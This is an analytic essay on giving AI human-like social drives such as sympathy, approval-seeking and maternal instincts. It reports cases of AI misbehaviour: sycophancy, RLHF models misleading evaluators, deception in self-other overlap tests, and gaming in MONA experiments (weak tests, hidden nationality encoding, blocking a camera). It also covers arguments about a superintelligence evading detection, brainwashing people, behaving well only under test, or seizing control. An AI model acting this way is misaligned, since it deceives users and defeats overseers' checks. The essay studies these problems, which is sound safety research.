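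Byrnes expects a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive to maximize pleasure regardless of what people want, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips or replacing them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Loosemore discusses an older version of this story, in which an AI puts everybody on a dopamine drip, and calls it incoherent. He thinks a machine that believed benevolence could mean forcing people into this would be too confused to count as superintelligent. His objection doesn't apply to Byrnes's AI, which could know exactly what people mean by benevolence and how much they would hate being put on the drip. It would still have a reason to do it, because its reward depends on how people feel, and they would feel wonderful once they were on the drip.

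According to Byrnes, sympathy gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and he counts the lobotomies of the past among its effects. The wish for approval, and the respect for other people's preferences that grows out of it, is usually the stronger motive. He therefore wants a machine to have both drives, in the right proportion. He argues that since sympathy would override everything else if it were strong enough and do nothing if it were weak enough, there should be a range in between where it does some good without taking over. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is.

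The range of suitable strengths for sympathy could also disappear as the machine gets more powerful. Suppose sympathy has strength w, and an ordinary kindness gives somebody 1 unit of happiness and takes 0.2 units of effort. The machine will do it if w is above 0.2. Suppose also that overriding a person's wishes carries a penalty of 5 units in lost self-respect, and that force can give her at most 10 units of happiness. The machine will use force only if w is above 0.5, so any strength between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the behavior we want. If better technology raises the 10 units to 100, the machine will use force whenever w is above 0.05, and every strength that makes it kind also makes it dangerous. To avoid this, the penalty would have to grow with the happiness that force could produce, or the machine would have to refuse some acts however much happiness they would bring.

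### Which beings count

A sympathetic machine must also identify who has feelings worth responding to. People's innate detectors respond to cues such as faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. Byrnes thinks these reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. Concern for creatures in between varies. Some people care about flies, and some start caring about bees after reading a blog post or because their friends do. He also speculates that until about three thousand years ago, realistic images looked alive to adults in the Near East, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues.

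A machine whose detectors missed people might care about them as little as most of us care about bacteria, while one whose detectors responded to too much might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes cites the engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google language model, as a real example of misplaced concern.

He is inclined to tune the detectors to people only. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he notes that people mostly want this "when it's costless". A farm animal whose comfort raises the price of meat would get much less protection. Detectors for faces and voices could also make mistakes about people. They might respond strongly to a robot with a well-made face and hardly at all to a paralyzed woman who communicates by typing. The machine would then depend on what it had learned about who can suffer, and its programmers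 would have to decide whether that knowledge could overrule the detectors.

### Tying the machine's state to somebody else's

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man studied care in simulated agents that were rewarded for keeping internal quantities, such as energy, near a healthy level. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so the agent's state worsened when its partner's did. In three small simulated worlds, agents learned to help only when their states were coupled in this way.

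Suppose an agent's hunger is 2, its partner's is 6, and one meal relieves up to 5. If the agent responds only to its own hunger, it eats the meal, even if it knows exactly how hungry its partner is. If it also feels half its partner's hunger, its total hunger is 2 + 3 = 5. Eating the meal would reduce that total to 3, while giving the meal away would reduce it to 2.5, so the agent gives the meal away.

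This shows that knowing about a need doesn't create a motive to meet it, which is the gap Railton's account left open. But the researchers could connect one simulated agent's state to another's with a line of code. A machine can't read a person's hunger directly, so it would have to estimate it, and the grounding problem would return. A machine whose state was coupled to a person's would also gain as much from suppressing her hunger pangs as from feeding her.

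Some think empathy began as a side effect of how brains predict one another, which would mean people are born with some of this coupling. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that our ancestors had circuits for modeling other apes, and that humans later reused those circuits to model themselves. Empathy would then be on by default for anything we model as similar to ourselves. That would help explain why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect empathy to arise again in AI training, since a machine that has never been in pain has no pain circuit to use when it models someone else.

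Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create self-other overlap in language models by training them to process statements about themselves and about others in a similar way. They cite brain studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between self and other in a region involved in empathy, and people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain.

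The training used pairs of prompts, with no mention of honesty. In one prompt, the model was planning to steal an item and had to answer which room it would point out to itself. The other was the same but about a character called Bob. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, recorded the numbers produced at one chosen layer of the network, and adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets. For example, if the layer gave 0.2 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.6 and 0.1 for the second, the average squared difference would be (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 0.4.

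The models were tested on a story in which the model and Bob are both in a house and both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks where it is. Sending him to the wrong room counted as deception.

| Model | Deceptive before | When told to be honest | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
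| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The improvement mostly persisted after changes to Bob's name, the goal and the wording of the question, but it was less reliable in new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In one about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%. The two larger models also dropped about 0.4 points on a ten-point benchmark of general ability.

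Carauleanu and colleagues also checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. In a story where the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. The researchers also report less deception in a small simulated world where one agent could gain by leading another into a trap.

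These are large effects for about an hour of training, but they are weak evidence of care. When the model picks a room for itself, it has good reason to pick the one with the object. Training it to treat Bob's prompt like its own could therefore teach it to name that room for Bob too, without making it care about him. The story is also an odd test of kindness because Bob is a burglar, and a model that cared about the homeowner would have a good reason to lie to him.

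Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta suggests that a model with this training would have an incentive to separate self from other again if it went on learning from a reward it could increase by deceiving people. Researchers could test this by giving such a reward to a model trained for overlap and to an ordinary honest model, then comparing how soon each began to deceive. If the overlap didn't delay deception, it would be a poor base drive for a model that keeps learning.

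### Drives that don't depend on feelings

A machine driven by sympathy would drug people, because it aims at their feelings. Cannell would have the machine aim at their empowerment instead, so its reward would come from the toddler's four bits of empowerment rather than its own. The machine wouldn't need to know what she wants, because having more options makes nearly any goal easier to achieve.

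A drive to increase people's empowerment discourages the machine from forcing bliss on them, because someone unconscious on a drip can bring about almost nothing and so has almost no empowerment. This drive also needs less grounding, since the machine doesn't have to recognize pain, although it still has to identify who counts as a person and which events count as that person's choices.

But people often want to give up options. Suppose a woman with sixteen possible futures wants to adopt a child, which would leave her with four. Her empowerment would fall from four bits to two, so the machine would have a reason to talk her out of it. The machine would also be indifferent to pain that didn't limit what she could do. One could combine the two drives so that each accounted for what the other missed, but someone would then have to decide how many bits of empowerment should count as much as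 a given amount of pain.

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest treating human values as a core of emotions shared with other mammals, which human intelligence and culture have elaborated. For the core, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain, including care, play, fear and rage. A machine that began with a rough idea of this core should need less evidence to work out what a particular person values.

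In an assistance game, the proposal would improve the machine's starting guess about a person's preferences, but it wouldn't give the machine the aim of satisfying them. A con man may also understand that people love their children and fear being alone, without wanting to help them. If designers wanted to use the mammalian core as the machine's own drives, they would need to build in care and leave out rage, and they would face the grounding problem for each drive they kept.

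### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should try to give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, and a mother with her baby was the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. Evolution made it hard for her to ignore the baby's cries. Hinton said he didn't know how to build such an instinct into a machine, but that researchers should be working on it.

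Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of one LeCun had advocated for years. LeCun wants engineers to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within hard-wired guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important guardrails, and compared them to the instincts of animals. His proposal would put the drive in the guardrails, but an engineer writing the empathy guardrail would need a way for the program to detect that a person was suffering. LeCun's simpler example, a rule against running people over, is easier to write because a car can detect a pedestrian without detecting how she feels.

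LeCun also remarked that the drive to look after one's own children probably spills over to other small, weak and cute creatures. Hinton's proposal depends on some spillover, because people wouldn't be the AI's offspring. But parental instincts also attach to the wrong things, as when a small bird wears itself out feeding a cuckoo chick. Mothers also usually favor their own children over other people's, so an AI with a faithful copy of this instinct might look after one family, company or country even when that hurts the rest.

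In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes responds to people who say that AI should love humanity. He doubts that love needs its own engineering approach, because he thinks the principles behind it in the brain are probably not interestingly different from those behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, anyone building a maternal drive would face the same problems of recognizing feelings and choosing whose feelings count.

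The comparison with a mother also exaggerates how much control the baby has. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, what it eats or when it sees a doctor. A good mother rightly carries a toddler away from a busy road even if the toddler screams. Hinton hopes that AI would care about people enough to let them flourish, but the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. An AI that loved adults as a mother loves a toddler could, out of that love, stop them from taking risks they have chosen, such as climbing mountains.

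## Specifying approval as the base drive

A climber's protests would matter more to an AI that wanted her approval than to one that only wanted to keep her safe. A drive for approval also looks easier to build in than a drive to care, because people can express approval by pressing a button, and programs have long learned from that kind of feedback.

### Praise from a trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER. A person watches a program act and praises or criticizes it with buttons or spoken words. The program has no other source of reward. It learns to predict how much praise each action would get in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives no feedback, the program doesn't change its predictions, because she may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. It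 can keep using them when she is gone.

Training by approval can be fast. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, report that a program trained this way was clearing more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, and learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that taught themselves. The trainer also doesn't have to be good at the task, since someone who could never fly a helicopter by remote control can still see when it is flying badly.

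TAMER chooses each action only for the praise that action will earn. An ordinary reinforcement learner would try to maximize praise over the whole future, but Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it. Ignoring later praise also keeps the robot from repeating actions endlessly to collect more of it. If a robot that adds up future praise gets 1 point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it will do best by walking back and forth forever. Researchers who treated human feedback as an ordinary reward often ran into such loops.

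MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, question another assumption behind TAMER, that a trainer who sees the same act twice will judge it the same way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, a scale that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers had scripted the dog's walks. On the first two, it either cut across the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe path. On the third, it always took the detour.

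Workers who had seen the dog cut across the green gave the first step of the detour 9.8 on average. The average was −18.3 among those who had already seen it take the detour and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best path. The 9.8 was only just distinguishable from zero, but the first group clearly differed from the other two. The workers seem to have been judging whether the dog had improved.

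MacGlashan and colleagues express this with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they will go if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best path 10. For a dog that nearly always crosses the green, V is about 0, so the detour earns about 6 − 0 = +6. For a dog that nearly always takes the best path, V is about 10, so the detour earns about 6 − 10 = −4. The best path earns this second dog about 0, which fits the common observation that trainers give less praise as a pupil improves.

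COACH, the program by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses each piece of feedback to make the action it has just taken more or less likely, rather than storing a fixed score for that action. TAMER, which learns what feedback to expect, can go wrong when praise tapers off. If it has learned to expect 6 for the detour, and praise for the best path falls from 10 to 3 because the trainer now takes it for granted, TAMER will return to the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues saw TAMER unlearn behavior in this way on a real robot, which they taught five behaviors using COACH. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also settle on poor behavior, even when the trainer's feedback is exactly the advantage, and they proposed a version that provably avoids this.

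A designer who wants to build a desire for approval into an AI has to decide what approval means. Praise such as "good dog" may mean that the act was right, or only that it was better than last time. A machine that confuses the two will learn the wrong lesson, even if the teacher is sincere and attentive.

### From ratings to flattery

Developers of language models avoid some of this ambiguity by asking people to compare two answers to the same request. They use the comparisons to train a reward model with the formula given earlier, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

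Suppose a user has written a mediocre poem. The language model can praise it or point out its faults, and raters prefer the praise in 62 of 100 comparisons. The reward model will then score praise about 0.5 higher than criticism, because 1/(1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62. At this stage, the gap in scores accurately reflects the raters' mild preference.

The next stage of training exaggerates it. Developers adjust the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far its answers have drifted from those of the original model. The best possible compromise multiplies the original odds of praise by e^(0.5/β). If the original model praised half of such poems, the odds were 1 to 1. With β at 0.1 they become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the model praises the poem more than 99% of the time. Only with β at 1 would it praise as often as the raters preferred, and developers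 usually set β much lower than that. (Real training doesn't reach the best compromise exactly, but it pushes in this direction.)

A 62% majority can therefore produce a model that almost never criticizes a poem, even if none of the raters wanted that. Many may have preferred praise for this poem but hoped the model would be frank about others.

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and users in a small trial seemed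 to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the trial couldn't detect it because it measured only whether users were pleased.

Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how widespread the problem was. They compared how 11 leading models and people responded to accounts of personal conflicts and other questions about how to behave. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments, participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They were also more willing to use the model again and rated the flattering answers as better, so training the next model on their ratings would make it flatter users too.

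### Wrong answers that convince people

Flattery is fairly easy to recognize from outside the conversation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports something harder to notice. The researchers trained models on human preferences using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The answers were either responses to difficult questions about a text or computer programs.

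The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong answer as right, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. A method that examines models' internal activity can detect those deliberately trained to mislead, but it didn't work on these models.

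The time limit is realistic, since the people who rate answers for developers often have to work quickly. The evaluators might have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but on a hard enough problem an hour is too short as well. The experiment is more worrying than the GPT-4o episode because a company can tell its raters to mark down flattery, but it can't usefully tell them to mark down mistakes they don't notice.

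These results show that training on approval reinforces whatever answers earn it, but not that the finished models want approval. If a machine did want approval and continued to learn, it would have a reason to look for such answers itself.

### How a wish for approval works in people

People also want approval, but most of them aren't flatterers all the time. Byrnes thinks this is because human Approval Reward responds even to a person's own thoughts, so picturing a friend's approval gives a faint version of the real reward. A reward button can respond only to what the person pressing it sees. If somebody secretly pressed one whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to start wanting to be noticed following the rules, and to break them when it wouldn't be noticed.

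In Byrnes's account, the simplest effects of the approval drive are credit-seeking and blame-avoidance. If Zoe is pleased with me because I fixed her bicycle, I get a reward, so I will want to do more things that please her. This can make people helpful, but it can also lead them to sugar-coat bad news, pretend not to have noticed problems, and compete to take credit. On this view, sycophancy in a machine would be unsurprising, since the same drive already produces it in people.

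The drive for approval also leads people to follow norms, but only the norms of people they admire. Thirteen-year-olds tend to admire seventeen-year-olds and find forty-year-olds embarrassing, so they adopt the older teenagers' taste in clothes and ignore their parents'. The drive doesn't favor good norms over bad ones, so it may make someone honest or ruthless, depending on the company he keeps.

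Byrnes also thinks the drive for approval makes people enforce norms, since a girl who scolds a liar can win her friends' approval by showing that she values honesty. One reader objected that this works only if her friends already take scolding as a sign of what she values. Byrnes replied that anger has other origins. For example, a girl who wants pizza gets angry with her sister for arguing for sushi, and everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about what they dislike. Once people have learned this, anger at a liar can win approval. He didn't work out in detail how the anger in quarrels like the one over pizza arises.

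The imagined rewards matter most to his theory. He guesses that an ordinary person may think about how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride is the small reward people get from doing this while behaving in a way their friends would admire. He noticed that when somebody important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he immediately wants to reread it, and he suspects that as he rereads, he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

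Over time, these rewards also influence which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire reading and look down on solitary walks will tend to say restlessness kept him from his book. Among friends who love the outdoors, the same person might say he is addicted to books and ought to get out more. He has the same urges to read and to walk in both cases, but which urge he wants to have depends on his friends.

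This changes how Learner B behaves in the earlier example. B lost 2 only if the teacher saw it take the toy, so it always took the toy in an empty room. But if B loses 1.2 just from picturing her reaction, taking the toy there is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and B leaves it alone, at least while picturing her reaction keeps that effect.

The evidence for this account is mostly everyday observation and introspection. The account explains how a motive that depends on other people can operate when they are absent, which a reward for visible behavior doesn't explain. But the drive it describes is harder to build, because the machine's reward function would have to detect that a person feels something, that the feeling is about the machine, and that the machine is now thinking about that feeling. The grounding problem is therefore at least as serious as it was for sympathy.

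### Two ways to become proud of a virtue

Even if designers could build this drive, they would still have to get the machine to take pride in the right things. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways this could happen, using the example of a man named Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is wonderful. He sees that they are pleased when he talks about it, starts to imagine their pleasure when they aren't there, and eventually takes pride in his knowledge. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets another enthusiast, some of his pleasure in wine turns into admiration for that person. Since that person would admire a connoisseur, Bob becomes proud of being one.

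The person-first route looks much more useful for an AI because its designers could choose whose approval it wanted, perhaps with software that recognizes particular people on video. Minsky's theory similarly rules out praise from strangers. The designers could pick someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes calls Hugh.

He worries that the machine would learn to seem honest to Hugh instead of being honest, because Hugh reacts to how it comes across. Suppose the machine gives Hugh 100 answers. Eighty are true and sound true, and Hugh approves of them. Ten are true but sound evasive, and he disapproves. Ten are false but sound true, and he approves. Sounding honest predicts his reaction all 100 times, while being honest predicts it only 80 times, so a learner that looks for what earns approval will settle on sounding honest.

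Byrnes doubts that the machine would learn real honesty before it discovered anything sneakier. Designers might hope for that order because they could then stop this part of its learning in time. The research on misleading answers gives Byrnes some support, since ordinary preference training made those models more convincing but not more accurate.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. The machine he has in mind, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would start with an aversion to being confused and a delight in understanding things. Any capable machine needs to understand the world, so this desire alone does little for safety. But Byrnes thinks that in people like him it develops into pride in being clear and truthful with others. He says he hardly minds being disliked for disagreeing if he is confident he is right, but he hates being caught in a lie, even by people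 who wouldn't mind.

Byrnes isn't sure how the delight in understanding turns into a wish to share it. He once attributed it partly to a mistaken belief that other people have the same interests. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the boss in a video game and beams with joy when they do, even if they say they don't care. If the wish to share depended on such a mistake, a more intelligent machine would correct it and might lose the wish. Byrnes now leans towards explaining the wish by a kind of cross-talk between one's own excitement and thoughts about other people, which might be more likely to survive in such a machine, but he hasn't worked out the details. He admits that the scheme looks convoluted, and that he may like it partly because it resembles him.

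Byrnes's argument against the person-first route is stronger than his argument for the alternative. Many people love understanding things and still lie about their expenses, so curiosity does not reliably lead to honesty. A machine that took pride in telling the truth might also tell it cruelly to a frightened patient. Byrnes would keep some desire for real people's approval, because the machine has to want to share its insights with them and because this desire has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness. That would bring back some of the temptation to flatter, and he says designers would have to balance the two.

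### Asking the judge about the plan

In the same post, Byrnes considers machines that want to be helpful assistants. If such a machine wants people's immediate approval, he expects sycophancy. If it wants their eventual approval, he expects it to brainwash them. If it wants to live up to the common idea of a helpful person, he still expects sycophancy, because most people don't think it kind or helpful to keep insisting that someone is wrong.

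Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also helped develop training on human ratings, proposed a different way to use approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly if he could consider it at length. This hypothetical Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time and the benefit of hindsight, because Arthur only has to predict his rating. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, Hugh can in theory think hard about each one, so the two together could be much smarter than Hugh alone.

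Like TAMER, Arthur chooses the act with the highest predicted approval and doesn't try to accumulate approval over time. The two differ in their trainers. An evaluator with ten minutes might accept a faulty program, but one with a week and a team of engineers probably wouldn't. If Arthur could predict the second judgment, he would have no reason to write a program that only looked right. But if Hugh evaluates a plan in hindsight, after it has changed his mind about what matters, he is no longer an independent judge of it.

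Byrnes defends the basic idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA is a training scheme that Christiano developed for building such agents, and Byrnes thinks it wouldn't work. He starts from an argument by the researcher Abram Demski. If a machine tries to maximize the output of a scoring program, it will edit the program to give higher scores. The remedy is to have the machine judge each plan with its current scoring program, which gives a low score to the plan of editing it. Similarly, if a machine tries to maximize a person's future approval, it may deceive or brainwash her. But if it judges its plans by what she would think of them now, brainwashing gets a low score because she doesn't want to be brainwashed.

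Suppose Hugh would rate an honest report 6 when he read it and a false but delightful one 9. A machine that wants his approval when he reads the report will write the false one. But if Hugh heard each plan in full today, including whether the report would be false, he might rate the honest plan 6 and the false one −10. A machine that acts on the judgment he would make today will write the honest report.

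Byrnes argues that human pride already works this way. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who hates lying, and Alex would love to hear Hugh praise his honesty. He could trick Hugh into praising it, but when he considers this, he imagines how Hugh would react to the trick. That thought is unpleasant, so he tends to drop the plan, even though the real Hugh would never find out. The imagined judge doesn't have to be alive or even real. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon hero, and they don't try to manipulate the cartoon hero into liking them.

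This is a good answer to the claim that wanting approval must lead to manipulation. But it shows only that people sometimes resist the temptation, and Byrnes admits that Alex might go ahead with the trick if other motives outweighed his discomfort. Demski's two problems also remain. A real person can't inspect millions of plans, so the machine needs a learned substitute for the judge, and the substitute will sometimes be wrong. The judge may also not understand the plan. If the machine is thinking about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an imagined Hugh who has never heard of them can't tell whether they are a good idea.

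Searching through more plans makes the first problem worse. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is terrible but gets the highest possible score from the substitute judge. A machine that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it because of the judge's mistake. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects similar doubts, including that an approval-directed agent may turn out to be one more system that maximizes a score. A defender could reply that Hugh would disapprove of searching so hard for a high score, but someone would then have to specify what the agent does instead.

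Another objection, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Alex occasionally meets Hugh and can learn that he misjudged him, but a man who imagines a cartoon hero's approval never gets such a correction. More contact with the real judge would help, but it would also give the machine more chances to learn what fools him. Byrnes replied that he was giving an example of something minds can do and had no plan for building it.

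### Letting the overseer do the looking ahead

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built and tested something close to an approval-directed agent. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses tricks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible, even if one of them was disabling a check.

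MONA breaks this connection by training each action only on an immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer foresees those benefits. She gives no extra approval to a strategy she can't understand, so training doesn't encourage it.

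In one of the team's experiments, a language model wrote tests and then the code to be tested, and its reward depended on whether the code passed. In an example with invented numbers, the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and weak ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training favors the weak tests because it credits the choice of tests with the later result. Under MONA, the overseer reads and scores the tests before the model writes any code. If she gives the thorough tests 0.8 and the weak ones 0.2, training favors the thorough tests, and the model must then write code that passes them.

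The actual models behaved much like this. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, which raised its scores without a matching improvement in its code, while MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, with a reward that favored applicants of certain nationalities. The summaries weren't supposed to reveal nationality, but ordinary training taught the model to encode it in them, and MONA did not. In a third, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended.

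The team designed these tasks to contain a multi-step trick, and most of them were very short, so they are better evidence for the principle than for how it would work on a month-long project. One drawback of the method is that training will discourage a surprising first move if the overseer doesn't see the point of it, even when the move would lead to a much better result. The overseer also has to form her judgment independently of the result. If she waited to see whether the code passed and then approved of whichever tests had accompanied success, the model would again have an incentive to write weak tests.

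MONA reduces the danger that Byrnes expects from a wish for eventual approval, because a machine trained with it isn't rewarded for gradually changing what people want. It does much less about sycophancy, because flattering a poet takes only one step, as does writing a program that looks right to someone with ten minutes to check it. *MONA* describes its aim as replacing multi-step tricks with single-step ones, which are easier to address. They are easier to address when the overseer can check a step properly, for instance by running the code against tests that someone else wrote. When the step is advice about a marriage, the overseer may have little to judge it by except whether it sounds wise.

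## Whether a social drive lasts once the system outgrows its teachers

Most children end up knowing more than their parents about something, and they usually keep the manners they were taught. But they still live among millions of people of roughly their own ability, who can notice a lie and warn one another about the liar. A machine far more capable than everyone else would have no such peers. Even if its designers had given it exactly the drives they wanted, those drives might stop restraining it once no teacher could check its work or stop it.

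In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of this question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. He assumes a brain-like AI that never stops learning and could soon become powerful enough to take over the world. Some of the arguments depend on that assumption, while others also apply to language models.

### When nobody can catch the machine

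Taking the toy is worth 1 − 2p to Learner B, where p is the chance of a witness. When p is 0.01, that comes to 0.98. As B became more capable, it would get better at finding or arranging moments when p is low, so its behavior would get worse even though its drives stayed the same.

The pessimist thinks more respectable motives can fail in the same way. When a lie tempts Byrnes, he pictures somebody catching him and feels ashamed. According to the pessimist, he pictures this only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect. The wish for approval would then restrain only people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another. A machine with no equals could get more admiration by brainwashing people into adoring it and then altering their brains so they could adore it more.

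In a later version of the toy example, B lost 1.2 just from picturing the teacher's reaction, so it left the toy alone even in an empty room. The pessimist suspects that imagined reactions lose their effect without occasional real ones. Suppose the loss shrank by a tenth each time B pictured a scolding that never came. After two such occasions it would be about 0.97, low enough that B would take the toy.

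The optimist replies that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and fears failing at it in private as well as in public. His main fear can't be other people's displeasure, since he dreads exposure even in front of people who wouldn't mind the lie. A learner with this kind of pride might lose 1.2 from taking the toy whether or not anyone could find out. Taking the toy would then be worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at every value of p.

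Byrnes concludes that some social motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power but develop only under certain conditions. He warns designers against mistaking caution for such a motive, because a ruthless machine that feared exposure would wait until it had a very good plan.

One reader of Byrnes's post had more faith in caution and cited a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for risk-averse AIs. Such an AI would accept a small, safe payment over a takeover that might fail, whatever else it valued. Byrnes replied with a case in which cooperating is also a gamble. An AI expects a rogue rival to destroy everything, including the AI itself. It can seize control and deal with the rival, which works half the time, or it can give people honest advice, which works only if they follow it. Unless they are more than 50% likely to follow it, rebelling is the better choice, however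 cautious the AI is. The reader answered that a risk-averse AI would settle for a nearly certain reduction in the danger. That works only if people can offer one, and a more capable AI would also have a better than even chance of seizing control.

The most relevant human evidence would come from people with ordinary social drives who held unchecked power, but Byrnes offers very little of it. His pessimist cites the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. His optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute, and Lee's critics would point out that his government detained opponents without trial. Many rulers have been worse, but people who seize and keep power may have had weaker scruples from the start. Rulers also depend on others, such as guards who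 obey them, so none has been in the position of a machine that needs nobody.

If people do need an occasional risk of exposure to stay decent, the optimist hopes engineers could find out why and build a machine without that need. This hope and the reply about pride apply only to brain-like systems, since both depend on Approval Reward or something like it. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton warned at the Starmus science festival in October 2026 of a "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI detects a test and behaves well until it is over, as the company's cars did in emissions tests. The worry about exposure is therefore more general, since a language model could do this without any wish for approval.

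### Erosion by small steps

Byrnes wants his machine to care about how people's lives turn out and also to take pride in acting well. The pessimist expects the first motive to gradually weaken the second. A machine that wanted everybody to feel blissful, but was too proud to break society's norms, might bring that about by slowly changing the norms.

Suppose people think it normal to spend one hour a day in a blissful simulation, and the machine never offers more than 5% above what they think normal. If their idea of normal catches up each year, they will spend about 11.5 hours a day there after 50 years and all day after 66, even though the machine respected the norms of the time at every step.

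The optimist objects that this assumes a conscience that can't look ahead. A machine that cared about acting well could notice that its small steps formed a pattern, see where they were leading, and count that against taking the next one. The pessimist points out that human cultures drift without anybody deciding they should. The optimist replies that nobody with foresight is in charge of a culture, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead.

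The pessimist then objects that the optimist first called pride safe because it concerned how the machine acts and didn't push it towards some future outcome, but now needs pride to make the machine care about the future too. The optimist replies that people think of their lives as stories, which include both behaving decently today and leaving the world better off. This describes many people fairly well, but it doesn't show that the machine would give the distant future enough weight. Byrnes thinks the problem is a real danger in practice but solvable in principle.

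The optimist's reply depends on one machine being in charge. If a hundred companies ran competing machines, each might see where the norms were heading and still offer its customers slightly more than its rivals did. Apart from that, the argument isn't limited to brain-like systems, because any AI with both goals and scruples could face this conflict.

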